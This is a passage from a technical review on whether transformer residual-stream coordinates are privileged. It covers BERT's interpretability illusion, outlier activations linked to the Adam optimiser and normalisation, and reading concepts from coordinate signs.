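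*Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) takes the idea furthest and treats individual neurons as "an induced artefact" of the functions used to build networks. Bird's experiments support this fairly well for small autoencoders. They do not show that the activation function alone explains the detectors in AlexNet, where the class labels and the training method could also favour certain axes. The ResNet-50 comparison comes closest to testing that in a large image network, and there too single units lost their advantage without the activation function.

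## Reading BERT's final-layer coordinates as neurons

A transformer's residual stream, like the running vector of the modified ResNet-50, has no ReLU, so reading its coordinates one at a time might be unreliable. Researchers can still do it, because it requires only activations and a set of inputs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried it on BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in missing words. They were motivated by work on image networks, including Network Dissection. In their pilot on a single corpus, many coordinates seemed to have clear meanings, but many of those meanings disappeared when they tried a different corpus.

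### What the study read

BERT places a classification (CLS) token at the start of every input, and researchers often use that token's final hidden state as a summary of the whole sentence. In the base-size model, that state is a vector of 768 numbers. Bolukbasi and colleagues call each entry a neuron, but the entries are coordinates of the residual stream as it leaves the last layer. Each MLP layer also has 3,072 neurons in the strict sense, which the study did not examine. The looser usage is common in language research. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) also use it in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, explaining that the probing tradition counts any coordinate of a hidden representation as a neuron.

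The team ran 624,712 sentences through BERT without fine-tuning it. The sentences came from four corpora: questions from Quora (164,246), Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset (58,645), a random sample of Wikipedia (203,736) and online novels (198,085). To read a coordinate, they sorted a corpus by its value in each sentence's CLS vector and took the top ten sentences. They did the same for random directions, which repeats the 2013 comparison by Szegedy and colleagues using text instead of images. As a baseline, they drew sets of ten sentences at random.

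Two annotators from a pool of six looked at each set and noted any property the sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were looking at top sentences or random ones.

| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Average number of sentences in a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
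| Top ten for a coordinate | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) | 6.80 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) | 6.89 |
| Random ten | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) | 5.05 |

The annotators reported patterns in only 14 percent of the random sets, so they did not see patterns everywhere. The top sentences for a direction do tend to have something in common, whether the direction is a coordinate or chosen at random.

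The pattern shared by a coordinate's top sentences depends on the corpus. For coordinate 221, the top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, such as one by Eric Clapton. The top sentences from the question-answering passages began with a date and described events like a stadium plan or an air battle. In those from the novels, characters took things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Each list alone would support a confident description of the coordinate, but the three descriptions would differ. Bolukbasi and colleagues say there is nothing special about coordinate 221, and they counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per coordinate across the four corpora. It is unclear how many coordinates this average covers, because the table combines 25 sets from all four corpora, with five to eight from each.

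### Why the patterns change with the corpus

The paper traces the illusion to three causes. The first is that each corpus covers a narrow range of English and occupies its own region of BERT's space. A linear classifier could tell the four corpora apart with high accuracy from the CLS vectors alone. The top ten sentences in a corpus lie at the edge of its region, and the edges of two regions can contain quite different material. Pooling the corpora would not reliably have revealed this difference. For the same coordinate, the ranges of the top-ten activations from two corpora overlapped in only 38 percent of cases. In the rest, every top sentence from one corpus scored higher than every top sentence from the other, so a pooled list of ten would have come entirely from one corpus.

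The second cause is local clustering. As with images, the top examples along a direction may be neighbours. To test this, the team computed each top sentence's dot products with its ten nearest neighbours in the full space, and the dot products among the top ten sentences themselves. They then measured how much the two distributions overlapped. The overlap averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without (p = 0.0004). This supports the explanation, although the difference was not significant at the 5 percent level in two of the four corpora taken separately.

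Annotator error is the third. One annotator recorded 0.56 patterns per direction and another recorded 1.6, so some patterns probably reflect the annotator more than the sentences.

A few unusual sentences also recur across many lists. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 coordinates, and the most distant 1 percent of Quora sentences accounted for 48 percent of all top-ten places. Descriptions of different coordinates can therefore rest partly on the same evidence. These sentences do not explain the illusion, however, because it persisted after the team removed the most distant 1 or 10 percent.

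None of these causes depends on the choice of basis. Suppose a coordinate measured only sentence length. The longest questions on Quora might be about school exams and the longest sentences in Wikipedia about wars, and an annotator who saw only the top ten sentences would probably write down the topic as the pattern. The illusion could therefore occur even in a network whose axes lined up perfectly with its features.

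*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) instead attributes the conflicting descriptions to polysemanticity, meaning that a single unit responds to several unrelated features. The two explanations predict different results. If coordinate 221 responds to both song questions and dated events, either should raise its value in any corpus. If the patterns come from local clusters, a song question in a novel need not score highly.

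The BERT study includes a rough test of this kind. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each corpus into five equal parts by a coordinate's value and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one part to the next. Chance alone would produce a steady trend for about 1.7 percent of coordinate-word pairs in a single corpus. Within a single corpus, 23 to 30 percent of pairs had one, but only 1.9 percent had one in all four corpora. This drop fits corpus-specific structure better than a fixed list of features per coordinate, though noise in the word counts would also break some trends. Chance would still produce far fewer trends in all four corpora than the 1.9 percent observed, and they take this as evidence that BERT has some directions with a consistent meaning. They report these counts only for coordinates, so we can't tell whether random directions would show as many consistent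 trends.

They recommend testing every description on several datasets, and some later work includes a similar check. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) takes its prompts from The Pile, a collection of many smaller text datasets, and counts how many of these contribute to each neuron's top prompts. This guards against descriptions that hold in only one corpus. It does not establish that the model uses the direction, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats as a separate causal question. It also would not show that the coordinate axes are special, because a description of a random direction might also hold in four corpora.

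### Whether the coordinates had an advantage

Annotators found patterns about as often for random directions as for BERT's own coordinates, and those patterns covered as many sentences. Whatever causes the patterns, this procedure gave BERT's coordinates no advantage. This result is consistent with BERT's axes being arbitrary, as the rotation symmetry of the residual stream suggests, but it is weak evidence that they are.

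The samples are small. If the sets are independent, a rough 95 percent interval for the gap runs from 19 points in favour of the coordinates to 22 points in favour of the random directions. The mix of corpora also differed slightly. Novels, which produced the fewest patterns in both conditions, made up 6 of the 25 coordinate sets and 6 of the 33 random ones.

A larger sample would not fix the procedure's lack of sensitivity. When four out of five random directions already yield a pattern, the coordinates can do better by at most 20 percentage points. The axes and other directions can also do equally well on top examples and still differ greatly, as Bau and colleagues found when they scored AlexNet on a whole dataset.

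The symmetry argument is also weaker for BERT than for most recent language models. Those models normalise the stream only as each layer reads it, so one can fold the per-coordinate gains into the layer's weights. BERT normalises the stream itself after every addition:

$$x_{\text{next}} = \Gamma\,\text{norm}\big(x + F(x)\big) + b ,$$

where $\Gamma$ is the diagonal matrix of gains and $b$ is a learned offset. The result feeds the next layer, but it also goes straight into the next sum, and no weight matrix on that second path can absorb $\Gamma$. A rotated copy of the network would need $Q\Gamma Q^\top$ in place of $\Gamma$. With two coordinates, gains of 1 and 2, and a rotation by 45 degrees, this is

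$$Q\Gamma Q^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The entries of −0.5 mix the two coordinates, which separate gains cannot do. The symmetry would be exact only if all the gains were equal, and only for rotations that commute with the subtraction of the mean, so in a trained BERT it is approximate. Unequal gains therefore distinguish the stored axes to some extent, though probably much less than ReLU does, because a gain only rescales a coordinate, whereas ReLU discards half of its range. Some coordinates of a residual stream may also stand out because their values are unusually large, but this does not necessarily make them meaningful.

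A score like Network Dissection's would be a better test. A researcher would label sentences for properties such as tense or topic, score how well each of the 768 coordinates matches each property, and repeat the scoring after a random rotation. The score would use every sentence instead of a list of ten, and no annotator would be looking for themes. If the researcher matched coordinates to properties in one corpus and scored the matches in another, descriptions that hold in only one corpus would not raise the score.

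### Later studies of BERT's coordinates

Much of the later work measures how many coordinates are needed to encode a property, and two studies of BERT from around the same time reached opposite answers. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) found that a few coordinates reliably encode most of the grammatical attributes they examined, such as number and tense, across 36 languages. In *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, Hernandez and Andreas (2021) found that a probe needed ten dimensions or fewer to predict a word's part of speech to within five points of the best accuracy, provided that it could learn which directions to use. When they restricted the probe to BERT's stored coordinates, it needed more than half of them.

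The methods may explain part of the disagreement. Hernandez and Andreas started with a trained probe that could use every coordinate, then switched coordinates off one at a time without retraining the probe, each time choosing the one whose removal did the least harm. A probe designed from the start to use only a handful of coordinates could probably manage with fewer. Neither result shows whether the axes are special. If a probe needs many more coordinates than learned directions, the axes are far from the best possible basis, but they could still be better than a random one. And a probe that works with a few stored coordinates might work with a few rotated ones too.

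Other studies compare some coordinates with others. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023), which tests methods for finding the units relevant to a concept in BERT and two related models, uses a random ranking of units as its baseline. Blicharz and Grunwald used a similar baseline in their study of AI-written text. They trained a probe to distinguish AI-written text from human writing, using the 9,216 CLS coordinates from all 12 layers. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights drove most weights to zero. For each of six text generators, the probe consistently selected 45 to 62 coordinates, and a new probe restricted to these was 86.5 to 97.2 percent accurate.

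They also copied the values of selected coordinates from AI-written texts into the vectors of human-written ones. This changed the classification by a separate probe, which read all 9,216 coordinates, 10 to 16 times as often as copying the same number of random coordinates, but still in only about 1 to 8 percent of cases. The selected coordinates clearly carry more of the signal than most others. But the penalty would select some set of coordinates in any basis, including a rotated one. Repeating the procedure after a rotation would be a good control, because the procedure depends on the basis. If the stored axes matter, the penalized probe should need more coordinates or lose accuracy after the rotation.

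Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) used no corpus in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*. For each of 924 coordinates, they adjusted an artificial input to make the coordinate as large as possible. The optimised inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the most activating real word. They also did not resemble words. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest word was 0.124, lower than the 0.15 between "sofa" and "unit". Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single coordinates do not stand for words. This seems right, but the same could be true of every other direction. It is also debatable how much a coordinate's response to inputs that never occur in text reveals about its role in language.

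The closest thing to the missing test was done on other language models. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied 12 models, including versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen but none of BERT's type. For each linguistic property, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant people find a word, they found the residual-stream coordinate that correlated with it most strongly on one part of the data, then measured the correlation on a separate part. They repeated this after each of ten random rotations. They left out the first token, and the last one when it was punctuation or a special token, because these had enormous activations in most models and inflated the results.

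The stored coordinates did better than randomly rotated ones on all five groups of properties. The average advantage was small, between 0.018 and 0.054 in correlation, but it appeared in at least 9 of the 12 models for every group. A rotation that the team optimised for the purpose scored far higher than the stored coordinates in all 12 models.

Annotators comparing 25 lists of sentences with 33 would not notice a difference of a few hundredths in correlation, so the tie in BERT does not conflict with this result. BERT may well have a similar small advantage, particularly since its gains act on the stream itself. A dataset-wide score with a rotated control could show whether it does, but there seems to be no published one for a BERT-type model.

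## Outlier coordinates in the residual stream and the Adam optimiser

A few coordinates of the residual stream have values many times larger than the others. Engineers found these outlier coordinates when they tried to save memory by storing a model's numbers as 8-bit integers, a form of quantisation. The simplest scheme divides the range from zero to the largest absolute value into 127 equal steps. Each step is about 0.02 wide if that largest value is 3, but about 0.5 wide if it is 60, in which case the many ordinary values around 1 are rounded to a handful of levels.

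In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than the rest. These outliers first appeared in about a quarter of a model's layers and spread as the models grew, affecting every layer and 75 percent of token positions at around 6.7 billion parameters. At that size, one input sequence produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in the same six coordinates. Setting these six to zero worsened perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 600 to 1,000 percent, compared with about 0.1 percent for six random coordinates.

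The rotation symmetry of the residual stream gives no reason for large values to collect in particular coordinates. Suppose a stream has 1,280 coordinates and a feature adds a vector of length 60 in a random direction. The vector adds about 60/√1,280 ≈ 1.7 to a typical coordinate, and the largest contribution to any coordinate will usually be only about 6. The full 60 falls on one coordinate only if the vector points along an axis. Since six coordinates hold every outlier in a large model, something in the model or its training must treat the axes differently from other directions.

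### Kurtosis as a test for special axes

In their 2023 study of privileged bases, Elhage and colleagues reproduced the outliers in a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 residual-stream coordinates. They ran 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens through it and counted the coordinates that ever exceeded 6 in absolute value. A typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates. Dettmers and colleagues used the same threshold but also required a coordinate to exceed it in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6 percent of token positions, so the smaller counts they reported are not directly comparable.

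Any such threshold is arbitrary, which is why Elhage and colleagues used the kurtosis test described earlier. For an activation $x$ with mean $\mu$ across its $d$ coordinates, it is

$$\text{Kurt}(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2\right)^2}.$$

The predicted kurtosis of 3 for arbitrary axes follows from treating features as random directions. A standard way to draw a random direction is to sample each coordinate independently from the same Gaussian and rescale the vector to length one. This favours no direction, because rotating a vector of independent Gaussian draws doesn't change its distribution. Each feature therefore adds a scaled set of Gaussian draws to the activation's coordinates. The sum of these contributions is also Gaussian, so its kurtosis is 3.

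A single outlier coordinate can greatly increase a vector's kurtosis. Suppose 1,279 coordinates have size 1, with mixed signs so that the mean is close to zero, and the last coordinate is 20. The average square is (1,279 + 400)/1,280 ≈ 1.31, and the average fourth power is (1,279 + 160,000)/1,280 ≈ 126. The kurtosis is therefore 126/1.31², or about 73, and the outlier accounts for 99 percent of the sum of fourth powers. After a random rotation, the same vector would have a kurtosis of about 3.

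A kurtosis well above 3 shows that the axes are special, but a kurtosis of 3 does not show that they are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that features could lie exactly along the axes and still take values that look Gaussian. They consider this unlikely because they expect most features to be absent from most inputs.

### Ruling out the forward pass

Elhage and colleagues then looked for what was breaking the symmetry. LayerNorm was an obvious candidate because its mean subtraction and per-coordinate gains depend on the basis. They replaced it with a version that doesn't subtract the mean and uses a single gain for all coordinates. The model trained equally well, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed.

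Another possible cause was the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Adding a small number to a very large one loses digits, so it might help to keep large features in their own coordinates. If so, moving a trained model to a different basis should increase its loss, but the rotated copy described earlier had almost the same loss as the original. Precision could still have mattered to the gradients during training.

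To test this, they trained two more models with fixed random rotations wherever a layer reads from the residual stream or writes to it. These rotations separate the basis of the stream from the basis in which the layers operate, without changing which functions the network can compute. One model used the same rotation for every layer, and the other used a separate rotation for each read and write.

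| Model | Tails in the residual stream | Tails in the basis where layers compute |
|---|---|---|
| No added rotation | Heavy | The same basis |
| One shared rotation | None (kurtosis about 3) | Heavy, much like the original model |
| Independent rotations | None (kurtosis about 3) | Small, mainly in early layers |

Both models trained about as well as the original, so a transformer does not need outliers along its stored residual-stream axes to perform well. The basis in which the layers compute normally coincides with the basis of the stream, but the shared rotation separates them. In that model, the outliers appeared in the layers' basis and did not appear in the stream's. When the layers had no common basis, the outliers mostly did not form. Elhage and colleagues infer that a single layer has only a small effect and that many layers must be acting together on the same coordinates to produce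 large outliers.

The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, could explain this pattern. Adam, the usual choice for transformers, keeps separate statistics for each stored weight. The stored weights of all layers still refer to a common set of axes under a shared rotation, but not under independent rotations. Elhage and colleagues attributed the pattern to Adam only provisionally, because they had reached this explanation by elimination and an unidentified mechanism could still be responsible.

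### Why Adam depends on the axes

The simplest optimiser, gradient descent, moves the weights $w$ against the gradient $g$, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with a gradient computed from a small batch of data. If we rotate the weights to $Qw$ and express the same loss in the new coordinates, the gradient becomes $Qg$, and the next step gives

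$$Qw - \eta\, Qg = Q(w - \eta g),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The new weights are the old ones in rotated form, and the same holds for every later step. An optimiser with this property is rotation-equivariant. Momentum, which replaces $g$ with a weighted sum of past gradients, preserves it.

Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and another, $v$, of its squared entries:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g \odot g, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}.$$

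The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, the hats mark averages corrected for starting at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. On the first step, $\hat m$ equals $g$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ equals the absolute value of $g$, so every weight whose gradient is much larger than $\epsilon$ in absolute value moves by about $\eta$, whatever the gradient's exact size.

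A gradient of (3, 1) shows what this does under the 45-degree rotation used earlier. The table leaves out the common factor of −η.

| | Gradient | SGD step | Adam's first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original coordinates | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Rotated coordinates | (1.41, 2.83) | (1.41, 2.83) | (1, 1) |
| Rotated step turned back | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (1.41, 0) |

The underlying problem is the same in both coordinate systems, and SGD makes the same move in each. Adam moves both weights equally in the first system and only one of them in the second. Singh (2026) explains in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that squaring the entries of a vector does not commute with rotation. Squaring does commute with reordering the coordinates, and it removes their signs, so Adam is equivariant only under rotations that reorder coordinates and flip signs. Its update therefore singles out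 the coordinate axes, as ReLU does in a network's forward pass.

Singh demonstrated this on transformers that initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation of the queries and keys within each attention head. The copies remained indistinguishable under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam. By the end of training with Adam, the matrices that determine attention scores differed by 56 percent in relative size. The squaring argument applies equally to rotations of the residual stream, although this experiment tested only rotations within attention heads.

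The algebra shows that SGD does not favour any axis and that Adam could create outlier coordinates. It does not predict that large values will collect on a few axes, and Adam's first step even spreads the change evenly over the weights. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether Adam does create outlier coordinates.

### Changing the optimiser

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, compared optimisers on GPT-2-style models. They first confirmed that the outliers remain when the normalisation has only one gain or the layers have no bias terms. Models trained with Adam reached a kurtosis of 140. The kurtosis was 70 with RMSProp, which keeps a running average of squared gradients but not of the gradients themselves, and about 3 with SGD, which is the value for arbitrary axes.

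The SGD model was also the worst at predicting text, so it may have lacked outliers only because it had learned too little. An experiment with a 12-million-parameter model trained on synthetic children's stories partly addresses this possibility. The model's excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD with momentum, even when both versions were trained to the same loss. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach that loss, so this comparison is practical only for small models.

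Kaul and colleagues also developed OrthoAdam, an optimiser that keeps Adam's speed. It uses orthogonal matrices to transform the gradients, so that Adam averages and rescales them in a different basis from that of the weights. This serves as a rotated control for the optimiser. The outliers disappeared with no loss of performance, whereas they should have survived if adaptive step sizes caused them regardless of the basis. Together with a modified softmax function in the attention heads, OrthoAdam reduced kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1. The softmax change alone had left the outliers in place, so their disappearance can be attributed to the optimiser. Of the experiments on this question, this one best isolates the effect of Adam's choice of basis.

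Smaller changes to Adam also affect kurtosis. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that a larger $\epsilon$ lowered kurtosis from 29 to 16 in one transformer design and slightly improved its predictions. A large $\epsilon$ dominates the denominator for weights with small gradients, so their steps become closer to proportional to the gradient, as in SGD. A higher learning rate raises kurtosis. SOAP, an optimiser that works with whole weight matrices, reduced kurtosis sharply in two of three designs and by about as much as the larger $\epsilon$ in the third.

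Muon is another matrix-wise optimiser. It averages past gradients of a weight matrix into a matrix $G$, with singular value decomposition $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, and uses $UV^\top as the update. If $G$ rotates to $QG$, the update becomes $QUV^\top$, so Muon is equivariant to rotation. One would therefore expect a model trained with Muon to have no outlier coordinates.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, tested this on a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama-style model trained on 100 billion tokens. As is common, they used Muon for most weights and Adam for the embeddings. They also tried two changes to the architecture. The first was a normalisation with a single gain. The second added a learned matrix after the embedding layer and another before the final output layer. These matrices can spread large embedding values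 over many coordinates.

| Training setup | Excess kurtosis | Average score on 10 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 41.5 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 | 41.5 |
| Muon for the embeddings as well | 361.35 | 41.0 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings and both architectural changes | 0.04 | 41.4 |

Switching most of the model to Muon barely reduced the outliers. With only one of the two architectural changes, excess kurtosis was still 66.69 or 703.23, depending on the change. The outliers disappeared only with both changes, and they did not return when Park and colleagues extended training to a trillion tokens.

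This may seem to conflict with the experiments in which a single gain did not help. But those models used Adam throughout, whereas Muon on its own leaves the per-coordinate gains and the Adam-trained embeddings in place. Outliers seem to form if any one strong preference for the axes remains, so removing one of several causes can make little difference. (The large values in this table partly reflect model size. The kurtosis of a vector cannot exceed its number of coordinates, so wider models can reach higher values.)

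Other measurements also suggest that Muon produces weaker activation outliers, but the evidence is weaker. *Beyond Outliers* (2025) compares optimisers by the ratio of the largest activation to the median one. Muon consistently had the lowest ratio, but raising the learning rate increased the ratio for every optimiser. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), models fine-tuned with Muon had lower activation kurtosis than those fine-tuned with Adam on four benchmarks and higher kurtosis on a fifth. The differences were small.

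Muon also does little for a model that already has outliers. Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026), in *S2D*, used it to fine-tune an image encoder pre-trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and large outliers remained. This makes sense if equivariance is what matters, because an equivariant optimiser treats all directions alike and so has no particular tendency to move existing features away from the axes. However, they measured the outliers inside the feed-forward layers, where a nonlinearity gives the coordinates a special role whatever the optimiser.

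Chavan and colleagues trace the large activations to a few dominant singular values of the weight matrices. In one layer of SigLIP 2, an extensively trained image encoder, the three largest singular components accounted for 99 percent of the magnitude of the largest activation, compared with 19 percent in the corresponding layer of CLIP, an earlier encoder. Singular values do not change under rotation, so they can explain how large an activation is but not why it aligns with a coordinate.

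### What large coordinates do

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, argue that outlier coordinates serve to rescale the other coordinates through normalisation. They would then not be the useless by-product of training that one might infer from the optimiser experiments.

RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square, so a single large entry shrinks all the other coordinates that the next layer receives. If a vector has 1,279 coordinates of size 1 and one outlier of size 20, the root mean square is about 1.15 and each ordinary coordinate shrinks to 0.87. If the outlier is 60, the root mean square is 1.95 and the ordinary coordinates shrink to 0.51.

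The per-coordinate gains support this account. In models with persistent outliers, Qiu and colleagues found that the gains on the outlier coordinates were far below average, for example 0.006 compared with about 1. In our example, normalisation reduces the outlier from 60 to about 31, and a gain of 0.006 then reduces it to 0.18. The outlier therefore contributes little to the next layer directly, although it has halved all the other inputs.

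The experiments testing this idea used models with 2 billion parameters. In the standard model, the largest activation was about 6,000 and the final loss was 1.964. Clipping activations at 100 or less made training diverge, and clipping them at 1,000 raised the loss to 1.970. Another model replaced normalisation with a tanh function that acts on each coordinate separately, so that a large entry cannot rescale the others. The largest activation fell to 73, but the loss rose to 2.216 and training was stable only at a much lower learning rate.

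Clipping and removing normalisation may do damage for other reasons, so tests that supply the rescaling in another way are more convincing. Qiu and colleagues started from a model with gated attention, which already reduces the most extreme activations, and added a learned multiplier for each coordinate just before normalisation. The network can then create a large entry inside the normalisation step without carrying one in the residual stream. The largest activation fell from 2,800 to 640. In another version, a small gating network adjusted the coordinates after normalisation, and the largest activation fell to 430. The loss improved slightly, from 1.957 to 1.954 and 1.951 respectively. Both versions were still trained with Adam, so the size of the outliers depends on the architecture as well as the optimiser. Qiu and colleagues do not explain why training benefits from rescaling.

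A different architectural change did not prevent outliers. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models of 160 and 290 million parameters with a separate, protected channel for the answer, intended to reduce the number of functions the residual stream has to serve. Outliers formed again inside the protected channel, and pressure to make that channel sparse strengthened them. These outliers occur at the first token of a sequence, whereas those of Qiu and colleagues persist across most tokens. Still, the result suggests that giving a model more room does not help if the outliers still serve another function.

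The functional account and the optimiser account are compatible because they explain different facts. Without per-coordinate gains, RMSNorm scales a vector by a factor that depends only on its length. A component of size 60 would therefore shrink the rest of the vector by the same amount whether it lay along an axis or in an oblique direction. The need for rescaling explains why the stream has a large component, but not why that component lies on one coordinate. Adam's dependence on the axes could explain its position. Per-coordinate gains may help, since they make it easy to suppress one coordinate after normalisation, but they are not necessary, because outliers also appear in models with a single gain.

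This also affects how to interpret the results from OrthoAdam and Muon. A kurtosis near 3 means that no small group of coordinates dominates, but a large component could remain in a direction spread across many coordinates. In the shared-rotation model of Elhage and colleagues, the residual stream had a kurtosis of about 3 even though the same vectors had heavy tails in another basis. A measure that does not depend on the basis, such as the share of an activation's squared length along its strongest direction, would show whether changing the optimiser removes the large component or only moves it away from the coordinate axes.

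### Unusual coordinates and readable ones

A coordinate can be statistically extreme without encoding anything that a person could describe. Kaul and colleagues report that the same coordinates are outliers whatever the input, so they suspect that these coordinates are artefacts of the optimiser and represent no meaningful feature of the text. Qiu and colleagues also doubt that the outliers carry information about specific inputs, but they think the outliers serve a function. A coordinate that is always large could still carry such information, because its sign or exact size may vary with the text, and some methods read individual coordinates by their sign.

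*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) attributes a more specific role to outlier dimensions in language models, which is to favor frequent tokens. A coordinate that raises the scores of common words would be useful for prediction, and its role could be described. But it would act more like a standing bias towards certain outputs than like the detectors of input properties that unit-level methods usually look for.

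The damage from setting outlier coordinates to zero is not evidence that they encode a readable concept either. In the example with an outlier of 60, removing it raises all the other coordinates after normalisation from 0.51 to about 1, so every layer that reads the vector receives inputs about twice as large as in training. This change of scale alone could explain the sharp rise in perplexity that Dettmers and colleagues observed, although they did not separate it from the loss of any information the coordinates carried.

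The size of the outliers and how much the axes matter can vary separately. High kurtosis can come from a few extreme values. If we replace the 1,279 entries of size 1 with random Gaussian draws and keep the one entry of 20, kurtosis is about 74, even though the readable features may all point in random directions. Conversely, the coordinate-wise tanh function treats the axes specially but produced much smaller outliers than normalisation did.

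Training with AdamW does not force a model to keep its content in any particular basis. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* trained 125-million-parameter models with a penalty that encouraged their coordinates in a random basis, drawn before training, to be uncorrelated. The models adopted that basis throughout the layers where the penalty applied, and their benchmark results did not change. This shows that a model can work in other axes, but not how closely its features follow the stored axes without the penalty.

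The best evidence on that point is still the small advantage that De Varda and colleagues measured for stored coordinates over rotated ones, after excluding the tokens with the most extreme activations. Adam may be responsible for that advantage as well as for the outliers, since its per-coordinate statistics could encourage ordinary features to align with the axes. Training matched models with Adam and OrthoAdam and repeating the comparison on both would test this. If the advantage disappeared with OrthoAdam, Adam would be responsible for what little can be read from single coordinates.

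## Sign patterns in single residual-stream coordinates

De Varda and colleagues found that stored coordinates have only a small advantage over rotated ones. Nalagatla, in *Bag of Dims* (2026), makes the much stronger claim that researchers can read concepts directly from a transformer's stored coordinates, without training anything, by checking whether each one is positive or negative. On this account, a coordinate's sign represents the content and its size represents what Nalagatla calls confidence.

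The paper and what appears to be a later version, *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026), both come from Amazon Web Services. Neither lists a journal or conference, and neither seems to have been peer reviewed.

### How the method reads a concept

The method needs recorded activations and a list of example tokens for each concept.

1. Run every token in the vocabulary through the model on its own, and record the sign of each residual-stream coordinate at a chosen layer. For Qwen 3.5-4B, this gives about 248,000 patterns of 2,560 signs each.
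2. Pick 50 tokens that exemplify the concept, such as names of animals. For each coordinate $d$, let $p_d$ be the share of these tokens with a positive sign and $q_d$ the share among the rest of the vocabulary. The coordinate's score is

$$a_d = \frac{1 + |p_d - q_d|}{2}.$$

3. Keep the coordinates that score at least 0.75, and note for each whether the concept makes a positive or a negative sign more likely. This list of expected signs is the concept's prototype.
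4. Score any other token by the share of the prototype's coordinates on which its sign matches.

A coordinate that is positive for 90 percent of animals and 35 percent of other tokens scores 0.775, so it joins the prototype.

Nalagatla tested 175 concepts on four language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The best single coordinate for a concept had an average AUC of 0.77 to 0.84, depending on the model, where AUC is the probability that a random token of the concept outscores a random other token. Whole prototypes averaged 0.975 to 0.993. Setting every magnitude in the final vector to 1 preserved 60 to 93 percent of top-five next-token accuracy. Flipping a prototype's signs late in the forward pass lowered the logits of the concept's tokens by about 5 to 24 for most concepts.

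The method also worked on images and sound. In DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, 9 of 12 broad image classes had a coordinate scoring above 0.70. So did 11 of 12 in ViT-Base, which was trained on labelled images, and all 50 sound categories in an audio transformer. Assigning each input to the class whose signs matched it best was 93 to 97 percent accurate in these three models.

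### Sign agreement in a random basis

Most of these results would also be possible if the stored axes were arbitrary. To see why, take two activations $x$ and $y$ at an angle $t$ and a random direction $r$. The signs of $r \cdot x$ and $r \cdot y$ differ only if the hyperplane perpendicular to $r$ passes between the two vectors. Only the part of $r$ in the plane of $x$ and $y$ matters, and this part is equally likely to point anywhere around the circle. It produces different signs in two arcs of width $t$, out of a full turn of $2\pi$, so the chance of disagreement is $t/\pi$. Every axis of a randomly rotated basis is a direction of this kind. The expected share of coordinates with matching signs is therefore

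$$1 - \frac{t}{\pi}.$$

| Angle | Cosine | Expected sign agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 50% |
| 72° | 0.31 | 60% |
| 54° | 0.59 | 70% |
| 36° | 0.81 | 80% |
| 18° | 0.95 | 90% |

With 2,560 coordinates, the actual share of matching signs will usually fall within about two percentage points of the expected share. Two vectors can agree on 70 percent of their signs just because they are 54 degrees apart, even if no axis means anything. Counting matching signs roughly measures the angle between two vectors, which doesn't change when both are rotated together.

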